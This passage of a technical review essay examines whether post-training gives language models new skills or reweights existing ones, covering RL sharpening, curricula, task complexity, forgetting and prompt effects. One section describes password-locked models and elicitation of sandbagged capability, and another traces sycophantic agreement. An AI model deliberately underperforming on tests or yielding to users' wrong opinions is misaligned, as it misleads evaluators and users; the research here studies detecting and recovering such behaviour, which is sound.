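new probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward/β).

If the reward is the logarithm of the base model's own probability, this becomes the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. Power sampling therefore targets the distribution that reinforcement learning would produce if it rewarded answers for being likely. Tomihari and Sato also prove that a small increase in α raises accuracy only if likely answers tend to be correct. When they applied power sampling to a network with random parameters as a control, its answers became more probable but never became correct.

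This could explain why power sampling helped on Math-500, where the models could already solve most problems, and failed on AIME, where their most probable answer was usually wrong. In reinforcement learning, a program marks the attempts against the correct answers, which the sampler doesn't have.

Results on the same AIME problems support sharpening when the models get more attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that training raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8% on the 120 problems from 2022 to 2025. With 256 attempts per problem (pass@256), the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%.

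### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of an answer the training had improved. As the base model wrote each solution, software compared its most probable next token with the trained model's at every step. If the two matched, the base model sampled a token as usual, and if they differed, the software used the trained model's token. The Qwen Pilot Team's earlier experiment replaced tokens in a similar way, but Zhang and colleagues also examined which replacements matter.

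| Method, Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, answer must begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top choice wherever the two differ | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Taking about 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered nine-tenths of the improvement. The trained model begins nearly every answer with "Alright", and starting the base model's answers with that word alone recovered about a third. This is continuation priming with a single word, and it suggests that part of the gain from training was a habit of starting solutions in a useful way.

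Most of the improvement came from later choices, which simple rules could not imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work. When the software forced the base model to write "Wait" at positions where the trained model tended to, accuracy fell to 4.5%, so the useful skill seems to be recognising when a check is needed.

With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed method solved 67.5% of problems, about 6 points more than either model alone. Chance could explain its lead over the base model but is unlikely to explain its lead over the trained model. A trained model's own pass@256 may therefore understate how useful its choices are, because training also made its answers less varied.

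These results don't settle whether the choices are new. In an average mixed answer of about 6,200 tokens, the trained model supplied about 250 of them. The base model gave each of these a probability of at most 0.5, because it ranked another token higher, so it would almost never write that exact text by itself. It could still write a different correct solution, and most of the replacements only changed the wording.

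### Combining simple skills

Small improvements in individual steps can greatly raise a model's chance of solving a long problem, because the success rates of the steps multiply. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* to argue that reinforcement learning can create abilities. In their example, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training raises the rate per step to 70%, the model solves the problem 17% of the time (0.7^5).

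They tested the idea with four invented systems of algebra, so that models couldn't rely on memory. In one, a state consists of three letters, and combining two states adds the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z. For example, combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The models trained only on problems with one operation, then attempted problems with two to five.

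The researchers looked at problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps also predicted its success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy on single operations that they had previously mastered.

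Wang and colleagues count this as new ability because they define ability as solving a problem within a realistic number of attempts. But a model with a 0.24% chance of success on each attempt has a 73% chance of failing all 128, and it would almost certainly succeed within 2,000. If ability is judged over 2,000 attempts, training only made a rare success common. At least five of the six starting models were also already instruction-tuned, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a base model can do.

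For longer tasks, the distinction between adding ability and improving reliability stops mattering in practice. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 200-step task about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed 13% of the time. No practical amount of sampling would find a success from the first model, even though the second is only more reliable at steps that both can do.

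### Curricula for unsolved problems

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get models to learn from problems that they never solve. Each of their three rounds of training works as follows:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the software sorts the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
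2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solved rarely or narrowly failed to solve. The model trains briefly on these solutions.
3. The model then trains with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, some of which it can now solve occasionally.

The table shows pass@256 in percent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Math-500.

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Curriculum |
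|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which a model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem before training, and 226 of these became solvable. (The count may be somewhat off, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores imply 53 unsolved problems rather than the 86 they list.) By the measure that Yue's group used, the curriculum extended what the models could solve.

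The teacher's solutions may account for much of the improvement. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model extends the range of problems a model solves, and Cai and colleagues did not test a model that received the teacher's solutions without the reinforcement learning. The teacher supplied only a few dozen solutions, but LIMA's thirty dialogues were enough to change a model's conversation a great deal.

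The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved only 20.3% of Math-500 on one attempt, while the base version solved 76.0% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. At pass@256, it solved 23.3% of AIME 2024 and 12.2% of AIME 2025, while Zhang's group measured 68.3% for the base version over four years of AIME. Something in the set-up, perhaps the prompt or a length limit, probably held the scores below what the models could achieve. The models may therefore have already been able to solve some of the "unsolved" problems before training, and some of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form.

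### How to tell reweighting from a new skill

To show convincingly that training added a new skill, researchers would need to compare the trained model with the best performance anyone can get from the base model, not with its score on a default prompt. Four of these studies report single-attempt scores of 17.7%, 34.5%, 39.0% and 49.8% for Qwen2.5-7B on Math-500. Researchers would therefore have to try several formats and sampling methods before concluding that the base model can't solve a problem.

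Even then, 256 failures only show that the chance of success is probably below 1.2%. Researchers can look for much smaller chances by calculating the probability that the base model gives to each token of a correct solution from the trained model. Yue and colleagues did a version of this for two AIME problems and found that the trained model's solutions were about as likely under the base model as the base model's own more typical ones. But an average over a whole solution could hide one crucial step that is very unlikely. If the base model had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing that step, and every other way of solving the problem was just as unlikely, sharpening would be a poor description of what training had done.

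A rise in pass@256 doesn't prove a skill is new. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sharpen its own distribution slightly (α = 1.5), it solved more problems at large k, although the training contained no information about which answers were correct. A study of reinforcement learning could include a control model trained this way, and a study that uses a teacher could include one that only imitates the teacher. Any improvement beyond these controls would have to come from the rewards.

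Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps predicts how often a model would solve a multi-step problem if training improved only those steps. If training raises success on each step to 70%, the model would solve about 17% of five-step problems. A model that solved 50% would also have learned something about combining steps, such as how to plan them or notice its own mistakes. The high correlations that Wang and colleagues found suggest that most of the improvement in their experiment came from more reliable steps.

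## Controlled tests of what fine-tuning hides, moves or erases

Researchers can test methods for recovering hidden abilities by hiding one on purpose. Because they know the network still has the ability, they can measure how much of it each method recovers.

### Skills behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the other training prompts contained a decoy sentence, so that the model would respond only to the password. The tasks were writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake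 in a program, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a large benchmark.

They then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 answers worked little better than four. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the ability must have survived the training that hid it. Recovery on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

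The recovery also extended beyond the training examples. In some models each area of mathematics had its own password, yet training on solutions from one area unlocked the others. When a single model hid both programming and mathematics, training on examples of one task helped unlock the other.

Without good solutions to train on, the results were worse. When the weaker model Llama-7B wrote the solutions, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their hidden level of ability. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming skill but much less of the mathematical skill, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

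### Prompting the locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues report that few-shot prompting was sometimes not enough to unlock the model's performance on MMLU, partly because they had trained the locked model to answer badly even after a correctly solved example. But they made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, and they warn that the models are a poor test of prompting methods.

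Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues built tougher models for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They password-locked a base and a chat version of Mistral. They then made a second pair by adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that changes the network's internal activations as well as its output when the password is missing.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tried several ways of unlocking these four models. The "supplied opening" in the table is a short phrase at the start of the model's reply that commits it to giving the correct answer. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Scores are the percentage of answers the model got right without the password.

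| Method | Password only, from base | Password only, from chat | Circuit-broken, from base | Circuit-broken, from chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

On the circuit-broken model made from the base version, starting the reply with a few words scored 34 points higher than giving five solved examples. Someone who tried only few-shot prompting would have concluded the model could hardly do the task. On the circuit-broken chat model, every method in the table scored fairly close to 25%, the score for random guessing on four-option questions. The comparison doesn't include scores with the password, so it can't show what share of the hidden skill each method recovered.

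Fine-tuning did much worse on the password-only models than it had for Greenblatt's group, probably because Niyigaba and colleagues used only four examples in their main fine-tuning tests. Greenblatt's group needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. With so few examples, the results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 17 points.

Another way to hide an ability is to tell an ordinary model to answer badly. The parameters don't change, so the ability is still there. Niyigaba and colleagues did this with several chat models. On MMLU, five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27.3% to 73.0% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24.3% to 15.6%. Fine-tuning with LoRA on four examples brought Qwen to 57.1% and Mistral to 64.9%. Because the better method differed between the two models, a thorough search has to include several kinds of method.

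### How closely ordinary tuning resembles a lock

Locked models prove that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it, but they can't show how often ordinary post-training does so. Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons for caution. A password lock can work by a simple rule that switches between two kinds of answer, while a side effect of ordinary tuning may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. The training that hid the strong behaviour also gave the locked models practice at it. A skill that a base model learned in pretraining, without this kind of practice, may be harder to recover.

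For this reason, they think their results apply less to accidental failures than to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Recovering an accidentally hidden skill might take far more examples, so slow recovery in a chat model doesn't show that the skill was gone.

They also tested whether the timing of the lock matters. They trained small networks to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. Some were trained with the lock from the start, while others learned the whole task first and were then locked by fine-tuning. The first group needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Among the networks locked by fine-tuning, those with more fine-tuning were also harder to unlock. This suggests that long post-training could make a skill harder to recover than the short fine-tuning of 2022 or 2023 did, although networks with 18 million parameters are a poor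 guide to models thousands of times larger.

### Superficial alignment as program length

The superficial alignment hypothesis, as the LIMA study proposed it, is hard to test because it doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity they call task complexity:

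complexity of a task at score δ, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ.

Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many difficult tasks need only a short program when it has access to a pretrained model. What counts as short is a matter of judgement, so the paper plots score against program length instead of choosing a cut-off.

Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried three kinds of program. The first puts a prompt in front of the question. The second contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. The third contains changes to the model's parameters. Standard software libraries don't count towards the length, and the model itself compresses the text. A token to which the model gives probability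 p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and predictable text takes few bits.

Without a prompt or other help, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. With a program of about 150 kilobytes, the model reached 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on this.

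The smaller models needed larger programs. After pretraining, Olmo3-7B reached its best GSM8K score, 67.6%, with a program of about 0.6 megabytes, and its best score on the instruction-following test IFEval, 68.5%, with one of about 3 megabytes. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. After post-training, the models reached similar or higher scores with programs of about a kilobyte or less, and SmolLM3 reached 82.8% on GSM8K.

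The gigabyte figure probably overstates what SmolLM3 needed. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each take up about 6 gigabytes, so this program was about as large as a complete new copy of the model, and a much shorter one may exist. The post-training data for both models also included the GSM8K and IFEval training sets. If the model has already learned from those examples, a program no longer has to supply them, so some of the reduction is only information that moved from the program into the model.

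### A prompt is a short program

In these experiments, prompts were the best method only for the shortest programs. Training on some of the examples did better at medium lengths, and storing parameter changes did better at the longest. A rough calculation shows why long programs don't fit in a prompt. If prompt text takes 3 bits per token on average, 4,358 bits correspond to about 1,450 tokens, the length of an ordinary few-shot prompt. The 5 million bits that Olmo3-7B needed for its best GSM8K score would correspond to about 1.7 million tokens, far more than such a model can read at once.

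The best prompt may therefore leave a base model well below the score it can reach with a little training. The size of this gap depends on the model. For Olmo3-32B on GSM8K, a program the size of a prompt came within about 6 points of the best result. The smaller models gained more from longer programs.

But a longer program may also teach the model something new. Several megabytes of worked solutions contain mathematics as well as hints about format, and task complexity measures their total bits without separating the two. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied the same methods to networks with random parameters. A random network the size of Olmo3-7B never got above 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. So the examples were of almost no use without pretraining, but they may still have taught the pretrained model something.

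### Gains from more tuning data

In its strong form, the superficial alignment hypothesis implies that a few examples are enough. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 or more examples of mathematics, programming, instruction-following and questions that require several facts. Scores rose roughly as a power of the number of examples:

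score ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b).

If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The pattern can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%, but the models were still improving after a few hundred examples.

The content of the examples also matters. Llama-3-8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the GSM8K questions, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's only 0.24%. Preference ratings can therefore favour a much less accurate model, which weakens the support that LIMA's ratings give to the hypothesis, at least for mathematics.

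Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the mistakes in wrong answers. Most of the formatting improvement came within the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training data grew. They take this as evidence that post-training improves reasoning and not only style. This evidence is weaker than it looks. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem nearly always contains an error in reasoning or arithmetic, so these errors will fall whenever accuracy rises, whatever the reason.

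Their results refute the claim that a handful of examples is always enough, but they don't show that the additional examples create abilities. Training on more examples can also make a model use existing skills more reliably, and one of their results suggests that this happened. They asked Llama-3-8B about 100 news events from after its stated training cutoff, and it answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained none of this news, it answered 32% correctly. The fine-tuning can't have supplied the facts, so the model must have known some of them already or become better at guessing.

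Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should always specify a score. A model may need little information to do a task well but a great deal to do it excellently. This fits both sets of findings, but accepting it means giving up the strong claim that post-training changes only style.

### Training only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to divide the effects of post-training into shallow and deep parts. They trained only the last layer of Llama-2 base models to imitate the token probabilities of the chat versions. This layer turns the network's internal summary of the text into a score for every possible next token. The earlier layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, stayed unchanged.

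The adjusted base models, like the chat models, stopped producing toxic or unsafe replies in the tests. They recovered less of the chat models' improvement on other tasks. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved and the percentage of TruthfulQA replies that were both true and informative. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model and test | Base | Base, new output layer | Chat |
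|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| Llama-2-13B, TruthfulQA | 23 | 55 | 71 |

On GSM8K, the new output layer gave the 7-billion-parameter model 53% of the chat version's gain and the 13-billion-parameter model 62%. One problem asked for the total cost of several pastries. The base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it wrote out the steps and, like the chat model, correctly calculated the cost of each kind, but it then added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894 instead of 694.

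Chen and colleagues conclude that the rest of the gain depends on deeper changes to how the model reasons and uses context. This follows almost directly from the design, because training only the output layer couldn't make up the difference. But deeper changes don't have to add a new skill. Post-training could alter earlier layers so that the model uses its existing arithmetic more reliably, and training only the output layer couldn't reproduce that.

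A change to the output layer also isn't necessarily small. When Vergara-Browne's group applied the method to Olmo3-7B, it gave longer programs and lower GSM8K scores than other methods. They see no reason to count a change as superficial only if it happens in the last layer. So the percentages measure how much one particular layer can do, and don't divide post-training into style and substance.

### Comparing the machinery

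A more direct test is to find the parts of a network that perform a skill and check whether they survive fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) did this for artificial tasks generated by explicit rules in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They found that fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying capabilities. It usually added a minimal transformation on top, which they call a wrapper, that made the capabilities seem to have changed. When they fine-tuned the network again on a task that needed the old skill, it began using that skill after only a few training steps. Because these were controlled tasks, the result is weak evidence about how often large chat models work the same way.

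Niyigaba's group found something similar in the models they had told to answer badly. Attention layers contain many separate units called heads. The group compared how the heads' activity varied together when the models answered honestly and when they answered badly on purpose, then switched off a small set of heads at the last token of the prompt. This raised Mistral-24B's MMLU score from 24.3% to 53.0% and Qwen3-32B's from 27.3% to 64.8%. Switching off random heads helped neither model. The instruction to fail seems to have worked partly through a limited set of heads, without disabling the computation that finds the answer.

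Only one of these internal comparisons uses a real base model and its official chat version. It comes from Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, a study of why chat models give up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The method is as follows:

1. Run the model on a multiple-choice science question that it answers correctly.
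2. Run it again with a wrong opinion added to the prompt, so that it changes its answer.
3. Copy the output of a single head from the first run into the second, and measure how far the model returns to the correct answer. A value of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery.

To find the heads that retrieve answers in general, the team repeated this with a prompt that contained no opinion but had two option letters swapped. They found that an early group of heads carries the user's opinion and a later group retrieves the answer. The table compares the two groups in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The average effects are for the ten heads strongest in the chat model.

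| Group of heads | Shared between the two top tens | Average effect, base | Average effect, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer retrieval | 9 | 0.117 | 0.118 |
| User's opinion | 7 | 0.051 | 0.116 |

Post-training left answer retrieval almost unchanged but more than doubled the effect of the strongest opinion heads. A chat model that abandons a correct answer may therefore have retrieved the facts as well as its base model would, but given too much weight to the user's opinion. The chat template could account for some of the difference, because only the chat model received it.

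The study was not designed to detect lost facts. It compared the models only on questions that both could answer when nobody offered an opinion, which excluded any question whose answer the chat model had forgotten. Each question also listed four possible answers, and a model could still pick the right one even if it had become worse at recalling an obscure number from memory.

### Counting lost answers

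Average scores can also hide forgetting. If post-training makes a model fail 8% of the questions in a test that it used to get right, and get right 10% that it used to fail, its score rises by 2 points. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracked individual questions. It counted an answer as forgotten if it was right before a stage of training and wrong afterwards, and separately counted answers that went from wrong to right. The study tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions.

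Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, and larger models forgot less. The losses were greatest in Knowledge and Culture, while mathematics improved substantially. The Culture category contains only two sets of questions, one about sports and one about film recommendations. Training base models for reasoning produced a similar amount of forgetting and larger gains.

Some of these lost answers are only lucky guesses that didn't repeat. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of them:

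lucky losses = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after),

where k is the number of options. The first part is the share of questions that the model guessed correctly before training. With four options and 80% accuracy both times, it is 0.2/3, or 6.7%, and the formula gives 1.3% lucky losses.

This correction is probably too small. It assumes that questions the model guessed before training are no more likely than others to go wrong afterwards. Suppose the model's knowledge doesn't change. To score 80%, it must know 73.3% of the answers and guess the other 26.7%, and it will guess on the same questions both times. The chance of guessing right and then wrong is 1/4 × 3/4, so 5% of all answers will look lost. Subtracting 1.3% still leaves 3.7% wrongly counted as forgotten. Running the unchanged base model twice would give a better baseline, and would also account for answers that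 vary because the software samples tokens at random.

The prompts matter here too. Base models received solved examples to show them the answer format, while post-trained models received only instructions. Harmon and colleagues read some of the answers and found that models trained on code sometimes wrapped an answer in a program, or gave a number where the test required a letter. The marking software could count such an answer as forgotten even if it was correct. In models specialised by further pretraining, forgetting looked large when the test prompts had no solved examples and was much smaller when they did. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may record a failure to retrieve knowledge rather than its loss.

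The better evidence that ordinary post-training removes something is still Khalil and Mourad's factual-recall study, in which Gemma-3-27B's chat version recalled the areas of far fewer places than its base model did. The password experiments suggest a way to find out whether those facts are gone. Researchers could fine-tune the chat model on the areas of half the places and then ask about the other half, which the training examples couldn't have taught it. If recall of those areas rose to the base model's level, the chat model must have kept the facts. If recall didn't rise, the facts might be gone, but the circuit-broken chat model shows that a few examples can also fail to recover a skill that is still there.

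## What a gain from better prompting does and does not show

Retraining can reveal a hidden skill, but it requires access to a model's parameters, and most people can only rewrite the prompt. When a new prompt raises the score, they often conclude that the model had the ability all along. There are at least five possible reasons for the rise:

1. The model now knows which task to do.
2. The model has room to compute, because it writes out intermediate steps before answering.
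3. The prompt supplies information that the model lacked.
4. The marking software can now read the answer.
5. Someone tried many prompts and kept a lucky one.

Only the first two explanations clearly point to ability that the model already had. If the prompt supplied information, some of the ability came from whoever wrote the prompt. If the scoring software couldn't read the old answers, the model may already have been answering correctly. And if the winning prompt scored higher by chance, there was no real improvement.

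### "Let's think step by step"

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested what became the best-known prompt of this kind, "Let's think step by step". They started each answer with that sentence and let the model continue. The software then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed. The table gives the percentage of arithmetic word problems solved by text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model.

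| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Two solved examples, without steps | 33.7 | 15.6 |
| Eight solved examples, without steps | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight solved examples, with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Examples without reasoning steps show the model what kind of question and answer to expect. Two of them nearly doubled the MultiArith score, but six more added almost nothing. This suggests a way to test whether a gain comes from identifying the task. Such a gain should stop growing once the task is clear, and a different clear description should work about as well. Wrong answers under the old prompt can also help show whether the model was doing a different task, as GPT-3 was when it replied to a translation request with more French.

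The remaining 45 points on MultiArith came from a sentence that contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do the individual steps. PaLM, a Google base model, improved from 25.5% to 66.1% with the same sentence, which means the effect doesn't depend on instruction tuning.

Kojima and colleagues also tried openings that should not help. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%. So adding arbitrary words to the prompt was not enough. They compared 16 openings on the same test, so the highest-scoring one may have beaten the other good ones by luck ("First," scored 77.3%), but luck can't explain a gain of 61 points.

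### Room to compute

If a prompt helps by letting the model do more computation before it answers, the gain should disappear when the model has to answer immediately and should be largest on problems with several steps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models and found large benefits from written reasoning mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, immediate answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones, except when the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

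Longer answers don't always contain more useful computation. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin every answer with two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". Its score on Math-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. The average answer also grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. But some other openings produced answers about twice as long as the "Okay" answers, and the model scored lower with them than with no fixed opening. When the researchers cut off all answers at the same length, the "Okay" answers still scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

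The opening seems to work as a cue for what kind of text to write. In the data for a late stage of Olmo's pretraining, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced that word with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and repeated the training stage. When answers had to begin with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the original data. The original model could respond to that opening by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets.

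They also replaced Kojima's phrase "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. After that, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" scored 17%, and "Think step by step" scored 15%. So a prompt's wording can matter because of what followed those words in training, even if it means nothing as advice. The "Okay" result shows that Olmo could solve these problems before reinforcement learning, but not that it learned to from ordinary web pages, because the developers had deliberately added the reasoning examples.

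### Information supplied by the prompt

*ArguAgent* (2026) describes software that scores students' arguments in science classes. Adding five scoring principles to the prompt accounted for 89% of the improvement in its scores, and switching to newer models for only 11%. With the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1 agreed with the reference scores almost equally well (0.686 and 0.687, where 1 is perfect agreement). The principles spelled out what expert markers know and novices don't, so the prompt may have supplied information the models lacked about how experts apply the scale.

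One way to test whether a gain came from a prompt's content is to replace the informative parts with irrelevant text, keeping the length and layout the same. If the gain disappears, it came from the content. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether the content identified the task or explained how to do it. For example, in *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), models had to find the smallest set of features that was enough to produce a decision. One extra sentence told them to remove any feature if the decision stayed the same without it. With this sentence, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 58% to 75%, and that of Flash-Lite, a small Google model, rose from about 16% to 43%.

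The sentence may have reminded the models that the set had to be as small as possible, or given them a method they would not otherwise have used. A control prompt could ask for the smallest possible set without mentioning a method. If that prompt worked equally well, the models could already find such a set without being given a method.

A very short prompt can't supply much information. Wang and colleagues chose "Okay" from 20 candidate openings, a choice that conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, which is far too little to contain the answers to 500 problems. They also chose it without an answer key, by finding which opening led to the most agreement among sampled answers on 30 training problems.

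*GEPA* (2025) searches for better prompts automatically. A language model reads records of earlier attempts, describes what went wrong, and proposes changes to the prompt. The software then tests the new prompts and combines lessons from the best ones. It scored 12% higher than an earlier optimiser, MIPROv2, on problems from the 2025 AIME competition, and also beat reinforcement learning that used 24,000 attempts. But the finished prompt can contain rules learned from the results of GEPA's earlier attempts, so the gain isn't purely a measure of what the model could do beforehand. Researchers could remove those rules one at a time to see how much of the gain remains.

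### Answers the marker can read

The simplest test for a formatting gain is to mark the same answers again more leniently, as Lyu did. Kojima and colleagues did something similar by changing only the phrase that asked for the final answer. They compared a phrase adapted to the expected format with just "The answer is". The tests below have yes-or-no answers, and the scores are percentages.

| Test and final phrase | No steps | "Let's think step by step" |
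|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, adapted phrase | 12.7 | 54.8 |
| StrategyQA, "The answer is" | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| Coin Flip, adapted phrase | 12.8 | 91.4 |
| Coin Flip, "The answer is" | 53.8 | 87.8 |

Thinking step by step seems to add 42 points on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several facts, when the prompt uses the adapted phrase, but it lowers the score by 2 points when the prompt uses "The answer is". The score with the adapted phrase and no step-by-step thinking was 12.7%, which suggests that most replies contained no usable answer, since guessing would get about half of these questions right. On Coin Flip, where the model must track whether a coin is still heads up, using "The answer is" removes more than half of the apparent gain, but 34 points remain.

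Newer models also lose marks this way. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 50% of 120 tasks, fewer than the smaller Haiku 4.5. On 55 tasks it scored zero because it twice wrote prose where the software required a command in JSON. It solved about 60 of the other 65, or 92%, although those may have been easier. A prompt that fixed the format could raise its score a lot without making it better at the tasks themselves.

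Graders can also give an explanation a higher score when the answer is no better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested nine models on planning experiments to identify an unknown system. Detailed four-step instructions raised the judged quality of every model's predictions, but changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 points, and none was statistically significant.

### Keeping the best of many prompts

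Suppose someone tries fifty prompts that all have a true accuracy of 60%, and scores each one on 100 questions. The standard error of a score, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of fifty will on average be about 2.25 standard errors above the true value. It will therefore score about 71%, a false gain of 11 points. The false gain grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of questions:

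| Prompts tried | False gain, 100 questions | False gain, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 50 | 11.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 14.9 points | 4.7 points |

The false gain is usually smaller in practice, because researchers normally test every prompt on the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, all fifty scores go up together, and no prompt gets ahead. In the extreme case, every prompt gets the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong, so all fifty score exactly 60% and there is no lucky winner. If the correlation between the errors of any two prompts is r, the false gain is roughly

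2.25 × standard error × √(1 − r).

With r = 0.75, it falls from 11 points to 5.5.

Testing the chosen prompt on held-out questions, which played no part in the choice, removes the bias, provided the researchers don't keep revising the prompt after seeing the new scores. If the best of the fifty prompts scored 71% on the first set, its expected score on new questions is still 60%. The bias matters for base models because people who write openings by hand often try many and remember the best. If they compare that opening with one default prompt for the chat model, the base model may win by luck.

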